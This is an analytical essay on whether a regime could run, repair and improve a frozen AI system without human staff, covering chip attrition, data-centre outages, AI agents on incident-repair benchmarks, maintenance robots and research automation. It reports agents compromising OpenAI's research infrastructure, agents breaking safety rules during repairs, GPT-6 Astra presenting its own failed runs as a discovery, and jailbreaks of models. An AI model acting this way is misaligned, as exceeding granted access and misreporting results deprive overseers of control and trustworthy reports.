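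If every part can be moved from one server to another, the scarcest part limits the number of working servers. A regime planning for isolation would therefore benefit from stockpiling processors, power supplies, fans and cables, which cost far less than GPUs. It would also need technicians who could diagnose faults without the vendor's help, unless robots could swap the parts.

A regime that starts with more chips than it needs can also lose some before its AI has to do less work. The table shows roughly how many years it would take for the number of working chips to fall to the number needed, assuming no stored spares. The last column uses the invented ageing pattern above.

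| Chips at the start | Steady 3% loss | Steady 9% loss | 3% loss, rising after year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times the need | 7 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| 1.5 times the need | 13 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 times the need | 23 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| 4 times the need | 46 years | 15 years | 14 years |

If chips fail at a steady rate, each doubling of the fleet adds the same number of years, but once they start to wear out together, the second doubling adds only about three years. Keeping some of the surplus chips switched off might help by sparing them much of the heat and electrical stress that cause ageing. Kokolis and colleagues found that staff swapped GPUs about three times as often on one of two Meta clusters as on the other, and suggest that heavier workloads may be one reason.

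A freeze may create a surplus of chips. If half of a company's chips were training new models when a regime took over, the regime could use them for serving instead and double its serving capacity without buying anything. It could also ration requests or use more efficient software. Fortune (2025) reports the research firm Alpine Macro's argument that software released with new chips can make older ones faster too. However, a regime that had lost its engineers and suppliers might not be able to get or adapt that software.

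### What might fail before the chips

Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by GPU errors. Network problems caused three, file-system errors caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

Cooling pumps are likely to fail early because they have moving parts. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* lists pumps, bearings, batteries and capacitors (components that store electric charge) among the items whose failure rates rise with age. Most of these are fairly easy to store, and an ordinary workshop may be able to rebuild a pump. Gas turbines are harder to maintain without their manufacturers, and a regime that ran out of turbine blades might lose its power supply while nearly all its chips still worked.

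Transformers, which change the voltage of the electricity coming into a site, often last for decades. But manufacturers usually build the largest ones to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive. Losing a transformer could shut down a large part of a campus, unlike losing one chip in 10,000. If a campus had ten transformers and each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the chance of at least one failure within ten years would be 63 per cent. With one spare on site, the chance of running short in that time would fall to about 26 per cent.

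## Can AI and robots already do the operators' work?

AI can already do much of the software work of keeping a frozen model running, but it still makes too many mistakes to work alone. Robots can do only a few of the physical jobs. A regime could therefore run the model with fewer and less skilled operators than a company employs today, but it would still need people on site, and somebody who could restart everything after a total failure.

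### What there is to do when nothing changes

Weights don't wear out, and a regime that has frozen its AI never has to install new ones, which removes a common cause of outages. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by engineers who run Google's online services, attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes in live systems, such as new software or altered settings.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents at a large cloud service that gives a lower share. Faulty code caused 27 per cent of the incidents, problems with installing software 13 per cent, and wrong settings 12.5 per cent, or about 53 per cent in total. The rest came from causes such as hardware, networks, logins and other services that the system relied on. A freeze wouldn't prevent all of the 53 per cent, because old code can contain a bug that appears only under unusual load.

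New models cause particular difficulty. Engineers have no dependable way to check that a new version works well, according to Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*. Microsoft has other AI models judge a new model's answers and counts how many employees press the thumbs-up button. If the model is frozen, operators could record its answers to a few thousand questions on the first day and repeat the test every night. Answers vary a little from run to run, but because the weights stay the same, a marked change would suggest a fault in the chips or the serving software.

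Some problems arise even if nobody touches the system. For example, machines identify themselves to each other with digital certificates, and if one expires unnoticed, two machines that otherwise work can no longer connect. Software can renew certificates automatically, and a regime could issue its own decades-long certificates for internal use.

Security holes are harder to deal with. Researchers and attackers keep finding them in old software, and suppliers eventually stop publishing fixes. A regime could disconnect its data centre from the internet, but a surveillance system has to receive data from cameras and phones, so attackers would still have a way in. They could also target the model itself. Murphy and Underwood say that nobody can fully prevent "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that a model ignores its instructions, and that operators have to rely on monitoring and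 quick countermeasures. If opponents found wording that worked on a frozen model, it would keep working until somebody blocked it.

Programs can also deteriorate from running for a long time, which engineers call software ageing. For example, a program that fails to release ten megabytes of memory every hour would crash after almost nine months on a server with 64 gigabytes to spare. A simple timer that restarts the program every month would prevent this without any AI.

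### One incident from alert to recovery

Tian and colleagues tested AI agents (models that can run commands and use software tools) on working copies of online services. One was a demonstration shop made up of 11 connected programs. After 62 minutes of one run, the test system pointed the checkout program at the wrong software package while four other faults were active.

Alerts came in from several parts of the shop, and the agent had to work out which were related. It traced one group to the checkout program and its package. At minute 65 it restored the previous version (a rollback). The program's health check recovered by minute 70 and stayed normal until the test system withdrew the fault at minute 72.

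Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, faced the same type of fault in a different shop. It identified the right program, but then made two settings changes that didn't help and tried a patch that the safety rules blocked. It attempted a rollback only two minutes before the fault was due to end, and the repair didn't take effect in time.

In both cases, the right repair was to undo a recent change. A frozen system would have fewer such incidents, but the other incidents might be harder to fix on average, because operators can't repair an expired certificate, a full disk or a failing network switch by rolling back a change.

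### How often AI agents succeed

Several groups have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test incidents, for this work. Some, including Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) and Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, test only whether an agent can name the cause of a failure. Those that test whether an agent can repair a running system include *SREGym* (2026), SRE-Marathon, and the benchmark in *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026).

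| Source | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | Find the cause of a failure | Below 50% |
| Traversal | Find the cause, using 50 gigabytes of monitoring data | 25% |
| *SREGym* | Repair a live system, one incident at a time | 78.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Make a repair that lasts, without forbidden changes | 64.3% |
| Tian and colleagues | Repair about 60 overlapping faults while they are active | 2.3% |

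The results vary partly because the benchmarks define success differently. Fu and colleagues note that the original ITBench counts an incident as resolved when its alert clears, and that AIOpsLab, an older set of 48 tasks, accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards. An agent could pass either test with a repair that fails an hour later.

Their own test is stricter. An agent has an hour to repair a business application that is handling simulated customers. The service must then run normally for three minutes without the agent's help, and the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. The agent also fails if it damages protected data or changes something it had no permission to change. Ten combinations of model and software made 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result and averaged 59 per cent across its settings, at about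 $3.28 per attempt.

The agents usually found the right repair quickly, with a median time of 3.3 minutes to the first correct action. In 1,638 attempts, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, yet 672 of these still failed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often because the fault had left behind a backlog or damaged records. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by fixing a setting correctly and later raising it past its limit. Giving the models more time to reason raised the success rate by less than five percentage points.

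Better procedures might reduce these mistakes. An operator could require the agent to keep watching the service until it had been healthy for some time, and could block further changes until then. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that would be difficult for the best models, so agents may do better on routine faults.

The much worse result in the last row of the table, 2.3 per cent, came from a test under extreme conditions. The test system introduced about sixty faults in an hour, with around six active at any time, and removed each one after four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues also used cheaper models, with a budget of less than $8 per run. When one agent faced only five faults in a run, it dealt with 16.7 per cent of them from start to finish, although those runs differed in other ways too.

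The regime with 10,000 chips would normally have only about three to eight server failures a day. An hour with sixty software faults would be more like a cyber attack or a cooling failure that disabled many machines at once. AI agents would be least dependable in that kind of emergency, so the regime would want experienced people then.

Experienced people do much better than automated systems on at least one comparable test. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the broken databases, compared with 17.9 per cent for the best automated system.

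A success rate of 64 per cent wouldn't cut the crew by 64 per cent. Suppose the regime has two software engineers on duty at all times, which takes about ten people. If agents handled two thirds of the incidents, one engineer could probably deal with the rest, but keeping one on duty around the clock still takes five people. If the regime left broken copies of the model until morning, two or three people working ordinary hours might be enough for everything except emergencies.

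### What companies already leave to AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents doing this kind of work inside the company. Staff report that agents "excel at troubleshooting" the internal systems researchers use to run experiments. Several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved their questions to another human-staffed channel.

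This is good evidence that agents can replace some expert advice, but weaker evidence that they could run a data centre alone, because the people asking for help were skilled and often had to step in during longer tasks. OpenAI's specialists also remained available if an agent failed.

The same report says that in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. An agent that repairs servers needs permission to change them, and it can use that permission to damage them. A regime would want somebody who could notice the damage and cut off the agent's access, so it would have to trust at least a few people who understood the system.

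Google has automated much of the diagnosis of broken hardware. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that had been running for six months across more than 50 of the company's AI clusters. When monitoring software detects a problem, it takes the machine out of service and runs hours of tests. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, and the AI uses the test results and a map of how the parts connect to predict which ones are faulty. It then gives a technician instructions, such as to unplug a part and plug it back in. The cycle repeats until the machine passes the tests.

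The system finds more than 95 per cent of faulty parts, and more than 95 per cent of the parts it labels as faulty are faulty. Compared with Google's earlier hand-written rules, it cut downtime by 18.3 per cent on machines with GPUs and by 16.1 per cent on those with Google's own AI chips. After too many failed repairs, the case goes to an expert.

A system like this could suit a frozen regime. Wen and colleagues say collecting expert diagnoses for a new type of machine takes many months, but a regime that kept the same machines would need to do this only once. However, old machines might fail in ways the training data didn't include, so the AI could become less accurate just as failures became more common.

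Automated diagnosis also lets less skilled people do the repairs, because a technician who follows instructions doesn't need to know why a server failed. This is a small version of Cotra's milestone in which AI directs unskilled people. The regime might replace an uncooperative hardware specialist with a soldier who had learned to handle the parts without damaging them.

People still have to replace broken parts. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, uses software called Phoenix to test failed servers and return them to service automatically. If a server needs a new part, Phoenix notifies the data-centre staff and leaves the server alone until they have replaced the part.

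### What robots do in data centres

Robots in working data centres are mostly used for observation. They patrol, take environmental readings and let remote staff see equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports strong demand from AI firms for four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot, which can navigate a site, film it day and night and alert people to intruders. These robots could do some of a guard's rounds, but a regime with soldiers to spare would gain little from that.

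A few robots handle equipment. Data Center Frontier's *Will Robots Usher in the Lights-Out Data Center?* describes a robotic arm that the network company DE-CIX built in Frankfurt to plug and unplug customers' connections. The arm works at one fixed frame, where every socket is in a known place. Google has tested robots for managing hard drives and other equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics.

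Repairing a network link shows why the rest is difficult. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft's technicians repair one. They start by removing the transceiver, a small plug that converts between electrical signals and light, and pushing it back in after a few seconds. This works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, they clean the transceiver and the end of the optical fibre, because a speck of dirt can interrupt the signal. Next they replace the transceiver and then the cable, which may mean laying a new one alongside the racks. As a last resort, they replace the network card or switch.

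Hong and colleagues built prototype robots for the first two steps. One has a narrow gripper that moves neighbouring cables aside and pulls out the transceiver. The other separates the transceiver from the fibre, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. It can inspect an eight-fibre cable in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, but it signals for human help if it can't confirm that the parts are clean. The robots don't lay new cables.

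The biggest difficulties were crowded cables and the variety of parts. Large data centres use dozens of transceiver designs that fit the same sockets but differ in shape, colour and stiffness at the end a person or robot grips. Moving one cable can disturb others nearby and cause new faults.

Hong and colleagues rank automation from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 4, where every repair happens without human supervision. They placed their own work between level 2, where robots do specialised tasks under supervision or remote control, and level 3, where robots complete whole tasks with little supervision. In 2024 they thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away.

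A regime could make the job easier for robots by choosing equipment that suits them. In September 2025, SoftBank announced a cable-free server rack designed to let robots install, remove and swap whole servers, according to Robotics and Automation News. A robot could then replace a faulty server without having to repair it. But the regime would have to buy such racks before the freeze or rebuild its data centre around them.

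### Could a general-purpose robot do the rest?

Some manufacturers are trying out robots that could do many different jobs. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has tested humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik in its factories, on work such as carrying parts to production lines.

A robot that rarely fails at a single movement could still often fail at a long repair. If replacing a component took 20 steps, each with a 96 per cent chance of success, the robot would complete all of them only 44 per cent of the time. It could retry some steps, for example by picking up a dropped screw. But if it bent the pins in a processor socket, it might turn a cheap repair into the loss of a server.

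General-purpose language models can direct robots too. In Google's SayCan project (2022), a language model turned a request for help with a spilt drink into steps such as finding and fetching a sponge, and a robot carried them out with skills it had already learned. With a general model directing it, a regime's robot might take on an unfamiliar repair without months of special training. But the robot would still need the physical skill for each step, and somebody nearby to deal with failures.

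Hong and colleagues doubt that humanoids are the right shape for most of this work and prefer many small, specialised robots. Racks can be taller than a person, lifting heavy equipment above head height is difficult even for skilled staff, and fingers often don't fit between the cables. Robots seem even further from doing the electricians' and pipefitters' work. A leaking pipe or a burnt-out circuit breaker may be in an awkward place that no robot has been trained to work in, and a bad repair could flood a hall or start a fire.

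Robots also break down. Hong and colleagues warn that today's data-centre technicians could become robot technicians. A regime would gain nothing by using robots to replace ten people who could swap power supplies if it then needed ten robotics engineers who were harder to find.

### Sites designed to run without staff

Another approach is to design a site so that nobody has to repair it. In 2018, Microsoft sank a sealed container of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it on the seabed for two years, during which nobody could replace broken parts. After raising the container in 2020, Microsoft reported that the servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of similar ones on land. Its engineers thought this was partly because the container was filled with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and partly because nobody was there to knock against the equipment.

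The test suggests that a regime could keep a site running for at least two years without replacing broken machines, if it starts with some surplus. But these were ordinary servers, which produce far less heat than today's AI servers, and the container relied on a power supply and network connection that people on land maintained. Microsoft hasn't run a similar test on AI chips.

Data centres in orbit are supposed to work for years, so their planners can't rely on leaving broken machines in place. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* proposes building the computers, power equipment and radiators as standard units that a machine can pull out and replace. Each site would have spare units and a reserve satellite. Specialised machines and robots under human supervision or remote control would do the routine swaps, and visiting robotic vehicles would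 carry heavy tools and replace broken repair robots.

The paper's cautious estimate is that each megawatt of orbital computing would need 323 to 349 standard maintenance operations a year, including regular replacement of old equipment. That is nearly one a day, or about 900 a day for a gigawatt. Nobody has yet built an orbital site at this scale, and the paper lists reliable repair robots, and robots that can rescue other robots, among the technologies that engineers still have to develop. Even with those robots, a gigawatt site would need warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

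Designers of orbital systems accept this expense because sending a person is so difficult. A regime on the ground can send in a technician, so it has less reason to build for robots unless it can't find technicians it trusts.

### What happens when the AI itself is down?

An AI system that repairs a data centre may depend on the equipment it is supposed to repair. If one of the regime's 1,250 servers fails, copies of the model on the others can deal with it. But a power cut, a wrong network setting or an expired certificate that every machine uses could stop all the copies at once, leaving no AI running to diagnose the problem.

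Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, without any AI involved. A faulty command during routine maintenance disconnected its data centres from each other and from the internet. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to fix it, so the company had to send people to the data centres. Facebook was down for about six hours.

Wen and colleagues explain that if the AI service in Google's hardware system fails, hand-written rules take over the diagnosis, and human experts handle the cases that remain unsolved. Simple rules can compete with AI agents. In the test with sixty overlapping faults, Tian and colleagues found that a fixed set of rules with no AI had the second-best overall score and repaired at least as large a share of the faults as any AI agent.

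A regime could also keep a separate rescue system. Two servers, using 16 of its 10,000 chips, or 0.16 per cent of its capacity, could hold a copy of the model, the manuals and the repair tools. They would need their own power supply and connection to the equipment, and preferably different software, so that one bug couldn't disable both systems. They should also be in another building in case of fire or flood.

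Even a working rescue system might not be able to restart everything remotely. After a total shutdown, power and cooling have to come back before the servers can run safely. The network has to come back next, then storage and the login systems, before the servers can load the weights and answer requests. If a circuit breaker has jammed or a pump has lost its water, the rescue AI can identify the problem, but somebody has to go and fix it.

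Regular practice would maintain that ability, but automation gives people fewer chances to practise. Google's *AI in SRE* argues that as AI takes over routine incidents, trying to preserve unscalable manual skills is "counterproductive", and that engineers should design safety limits and supervise the AI instead. That makes sense for a company that can call on thousands of engineers, but a regime that had kept only a handful might have none who had ever restarted the system by hand when its first total shutdown came.

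## How much of the work of building better models can AI do alone?

AI agents can do many of the tasks involved in building a better model, and their success rate is rising quickly, but they probably can't yet build one without people. They do best when a computer can check the result, and worse at deciding what to try and interpreting the results of experiments. A regime that lost its researchers would need to replace both of those skills.

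### What a new model takes

Operators of a frozen model can judge success by whether the system behaves as it did yesterday, but researchers are trying to make something that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI, using a classification from Epoch AI, divides the researchers' work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The running phase also includes looking after hardware and serving models. A regime would still need both during a freeze, but it could drop most of the other work.

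Suppose a team thinks a model would learn more if it were trained on the most difficult text last. Somebody first has to decide whether to give the project chips that another team wants. The researchers then need a way to measure difficulty across trillions of fragments of text, and they have to remove duplicates and any test questions that have leaked into the training data. They train pairs of small models, one with the new order and one without, and repeat this at several sizes, because an improvement in a small model can vanish in a large one. If the improvement persists as the models get larger, they add the change to the code for the main training run, along with many other changes that might interfere with it.

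The main training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. Hardware can fail, as it did when Meta trained Llama 3, and sometimes the model starts getting worse partway through for no obvious reason. Engineers then go back to a copy saved before the trouble began, skip some of the training text or adjust the weights in smaller steps, and restart. A wrong guess can waste days of work on every chip. At the end, somebody has to judge whether the model is better overall or only better at the tests.

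According to OpenAI, a failure at any step can hold up the whole process, and as agents take over other tasks, the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck. In September 2026, people at the company still set research priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed unaided

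In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

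These were real tasks researchers gave to agents. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded, grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It updated the method for the November comparison. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the success rates a lot, because a team can usually tell whether a repaired program works but may not know for months whether an agent chose a good experiment. The rates therefore probably describe the part of research that is easier to check.

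The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would have risen even with the same agents. If they started delegating harder tasks, the figures would understate the agents' improvement.

In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Intervening might take a researcher at a company five minutes, but without researchers, many of those tasks would presumably have failed.

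The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. Researchers complained, however, about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

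The Rundown AI also reports that Anthropic's Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure therefore measures how much work people can hand over while they remain available, and a regime whose researchers had left would need AI to do more than that.

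### Watching a training run and writing serving code

The success rates of OpenAI's agents vary widely between tasks. EconoTimes reports that from 1 August to 18 October, the agents succeeded unaided at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25 per cent of those involving writing code for running and serving models.

The two figures suggest that agents are better at watching a system than at building one. They don't support the idea that AI can learn to run models sooner than it can learn to improve them, because monitoring a training run is part of building a new model, and serving code keeps an old model available. A regime would need some watching and some building whether or not it froze its AI.

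The monitoring figure could also overstate how well agents handle emergencies. If most training runs had no serious problem, an agent could score well mainly by reporting that nothing was wrong. Its success rate on runs with serious problems might be much lower.

Code that serves a model is hard to write because it has to divide the model among several chips, move data between them at the right moment, and share memory among many requests. A small mistake can slow every answer or corrupt some. OpenAI's engineers also use agents to trace slowdowns in ChatGPT, and OpenAI calls fixing those slowdowns "the hard part".

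A frozen regime could avoid most of this work by leaving its serving code alone. But it might have to rewrite some of that code to close a security hole, to use a different type of replacement chip, or to fit the model on fewer chips after many servers had failed. Without engineers, it would then depend on agents for a kind of task that OpenAI's agents usually fail.

The AI could check its new code, because the operators could send recorded requests through it and compare the answers with the old ones. If each attempt had an independent 25 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one working version 94 per cent of the time. The real chance would be lower, because attempts would often fail for the same reason. Even so, repeated attempts are more useful here than in research, where there is no known right answer to compare against.

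### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models by their "time horizon". METR records how long people take to complete a set of tasks, and models then attempt the same tasks. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people eight hours, its 50 per cent time horizon is eight hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November with a new set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, the time horizon would grow from 40 hours to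 a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

However, a working year on this scale might not mean that a model could replace a researcher for a year. METR (2026) noted in January that all the tasks in its set were then self-contained, while most human projects that last months require people to work together. None of the tasks included an exchange with a person, so they couldn't test whether a model with a long time horizon would need a manager's feedback.

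Equal multiples of task length may not add equal difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that took two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

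OpenAI's figures look much worse than METR's. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and a working week is at least ten times as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate, extrapolations from METR's tests give time horizons 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, but part of the gap may also come from how OpenAI counts success. If a researcher steps in to save time, OpenAI doesn't count the agent as finishing alone, even if it would have succeeded eventually.

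METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result bears directly on building better models, because researchers need good tests to tell whether a change has helped. If agents working alone can't write such tests, they could spend months making a model better at the wrong things.

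Newsroom America attributes the weakness to how companies train models. Training by reward has worked well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward if its benefits take a year to appear. METR (2026) found the same division when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of a strong result in an exercise based on training a small language model quickly. But it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development.

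Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch AI marked their work against its standards for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements.

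That doesn't mean the models could do 65 per cent of the job. They may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

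Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. In the earlier round, Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that could be run. That would be a serious weakness in a laboratory with no people, because a promising idea can't improve a model until it has been tested.

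### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that no major sector so far would have produced anything if people had stopped working in it. Farmers without modern machinery would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their crops, but the machines would produce nothing without farmers. The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other.

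Cotra bases three thresholds on this comparison. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, and parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner can only hold a good computer back. The table uses invented figures to show what this might look like in AI research, with the pace set at 100 when people and AI work together.

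| Stage | Pace without people | Pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 3 | 50 |
| Parity | 35 | 34 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

AI research has probably not reached parity yet. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep their best coding agents. At parity, they would have to value the agents more than the whole team.

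The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, although it hadn't run a controlled experiment. If AI explained all of it, removing the AI would cut the pace by about 47 per cent. Parity would then require AI working without people to sustain more than 53 per cent of the current pace, and Cotra thinks it might sustain none.

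Adequacy is the important threshold for a regime worried about researchers refusing to work. Until AI reaches it, the researchers could stop progress completely by all walking out, even if AI had been doing most of the work. After that, a walkout could only slow progress. Parity matters less here because it compares losing the people with losing the AI, and the regime would still have its AI.

If some researchers stayed, they might supply the judgement the agents lacked, and the regime could make some progress before adequacy. Adequacy is therefore the latest point at which a complete walkout could still halt progress.

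Reaching adequacy might not help a regime much against a strong rival. At 3 per cent of the normal pace, a year's progress would take 33 years. A regime that mainly fears its own unarmed population might accept that, but one competing with a foreign state would need AI researchers that work at roughly the rival's pace.

Cotra thinks that if agents had to do all AI research and engineering today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment shows one way this could happen. If nobody had noticed that the runs had failed because of the setup, other agents might have designed new experiments to explain a discovery that wasn't real.

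But Cotra isn't certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field slightly over several years. No company has a reason to test this, since handing research over to barely adequate AI would mean giving up nearly all of its progress, so a walkout could be the first real test.

### AI researchers before robot technicians

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years later. AI would then do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do it now. She thinks supremacy could follow within another year. These systems would probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's AI needs. After that, the main obstacle to automating chip factories, power plants and repairs would be making and installing enough robots.

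This order seems likely because research on models takes place almost entirely on computers, and a company with spare chips can start a thousand more agents without building anything. A robot technician has to reach between cables without disturbing them, and somebody has to manufacture each one. Lee, who expects robots to spread slowly, would presumably expect a long gap.

Research could still be slower to automate than running existing AI. AI's judgement may improve much more slowly than its coding, and even in mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers, its work needs reviewing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October, and that the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In AI research, a similar mistake might go unnoticed until a company had spent months training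 a model. A regime could also automate its data centre sooner by simplifying it for robots, as SoftBank's cable-free racks are meant to do, instead of waiting for robots that could work anywhere.

If research does come first, the expected order is reversed for models. Suppose the regime with 10,000 chips has AI that can do useful research but can't replace a power supply. It needs about 40 technicians and electricians to keep its site running, whether it freezes its model or improves it. Freezing the model would no longer reduce its need for researchers, because the AI would already be doing their work.

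Those technicians would be easier than researchers to replace with other people, though. A soldier could learn to change a power supply by following AI instructions, but couldn't quickly learn to judge whether a training experiment had worked. Which group a regime could replace first may therefore depend on whether it uses machines or people. It could replace researchers with AI before it could replace technicians with robots, but still find it much easier to recruit or coerce new technicians than new researchers.

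For chips, the original order probably still holds. AI may help design a better chip, but the regime would need a factory to make it, which would take far more physical work than repairing servers. Until it had one, its AI researchers would have to improve the model using the chips already installed. They would need some of those chips to run on and others for experiments. If they used 4,000 of the 10,000, only 6,000 would remain for surveillance, administration and everything else.

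OpenAI says computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink. A rival with equally good AI researchers and a steady supply of new chips could run more experiments and train larger models, so it would probably pull further ahead each year.

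## Does making more of the same chips need fewer people than designing better ones?

Making more of the same chips needs fewer people than also designing better ones, but the difference is probably modest. Stopping work on new designs might free about a quarter to a third of the staff at four of the companies behind today's AI chips. A regime would still depend on the remaining staff once its stock of chips ran down, which could take about ten years.

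### From a design to a finished chip

Nvidia's engineers design an AI chip by describing in code what it should do, simulating it, and turning the description into a map of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. A regime that only wants copies of the chip can skip this work if it has the finished map.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. It first transfers the map to a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. A lithography machine uses a mask to project the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer, add thin films of metal or insulation, and polish the surface. Repeating this for every layer takes TSMC about three months.

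ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Carl Zeiss, in Germany, is the only supplier of their optics, and longform.social reports that ASML had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, largely to expand its factories. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make much of the equipment for etching, coating and inspection. TSMC lists five major suppliers each for wafers, chemicals and gases, so it could probably survive the loss of one.

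The chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a base that connects them, a step called advanced packaging. A regime that copied the processor perfectly still couldn't use it without the memory.

### How many people a halt to new designs would save

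TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. The company counts its staff by grade, and an engineer who develops a new process may be in the same grade as one who keeps an old process working.

TSMC spent $7.9 billion on research and development in 2025, or 6.5 per cent of its revenue. If between a quarter and a half of that spending went on staff, at an average cost of $200,000 each, TSMC would have roughly 10,000 to 20,000 researchers.

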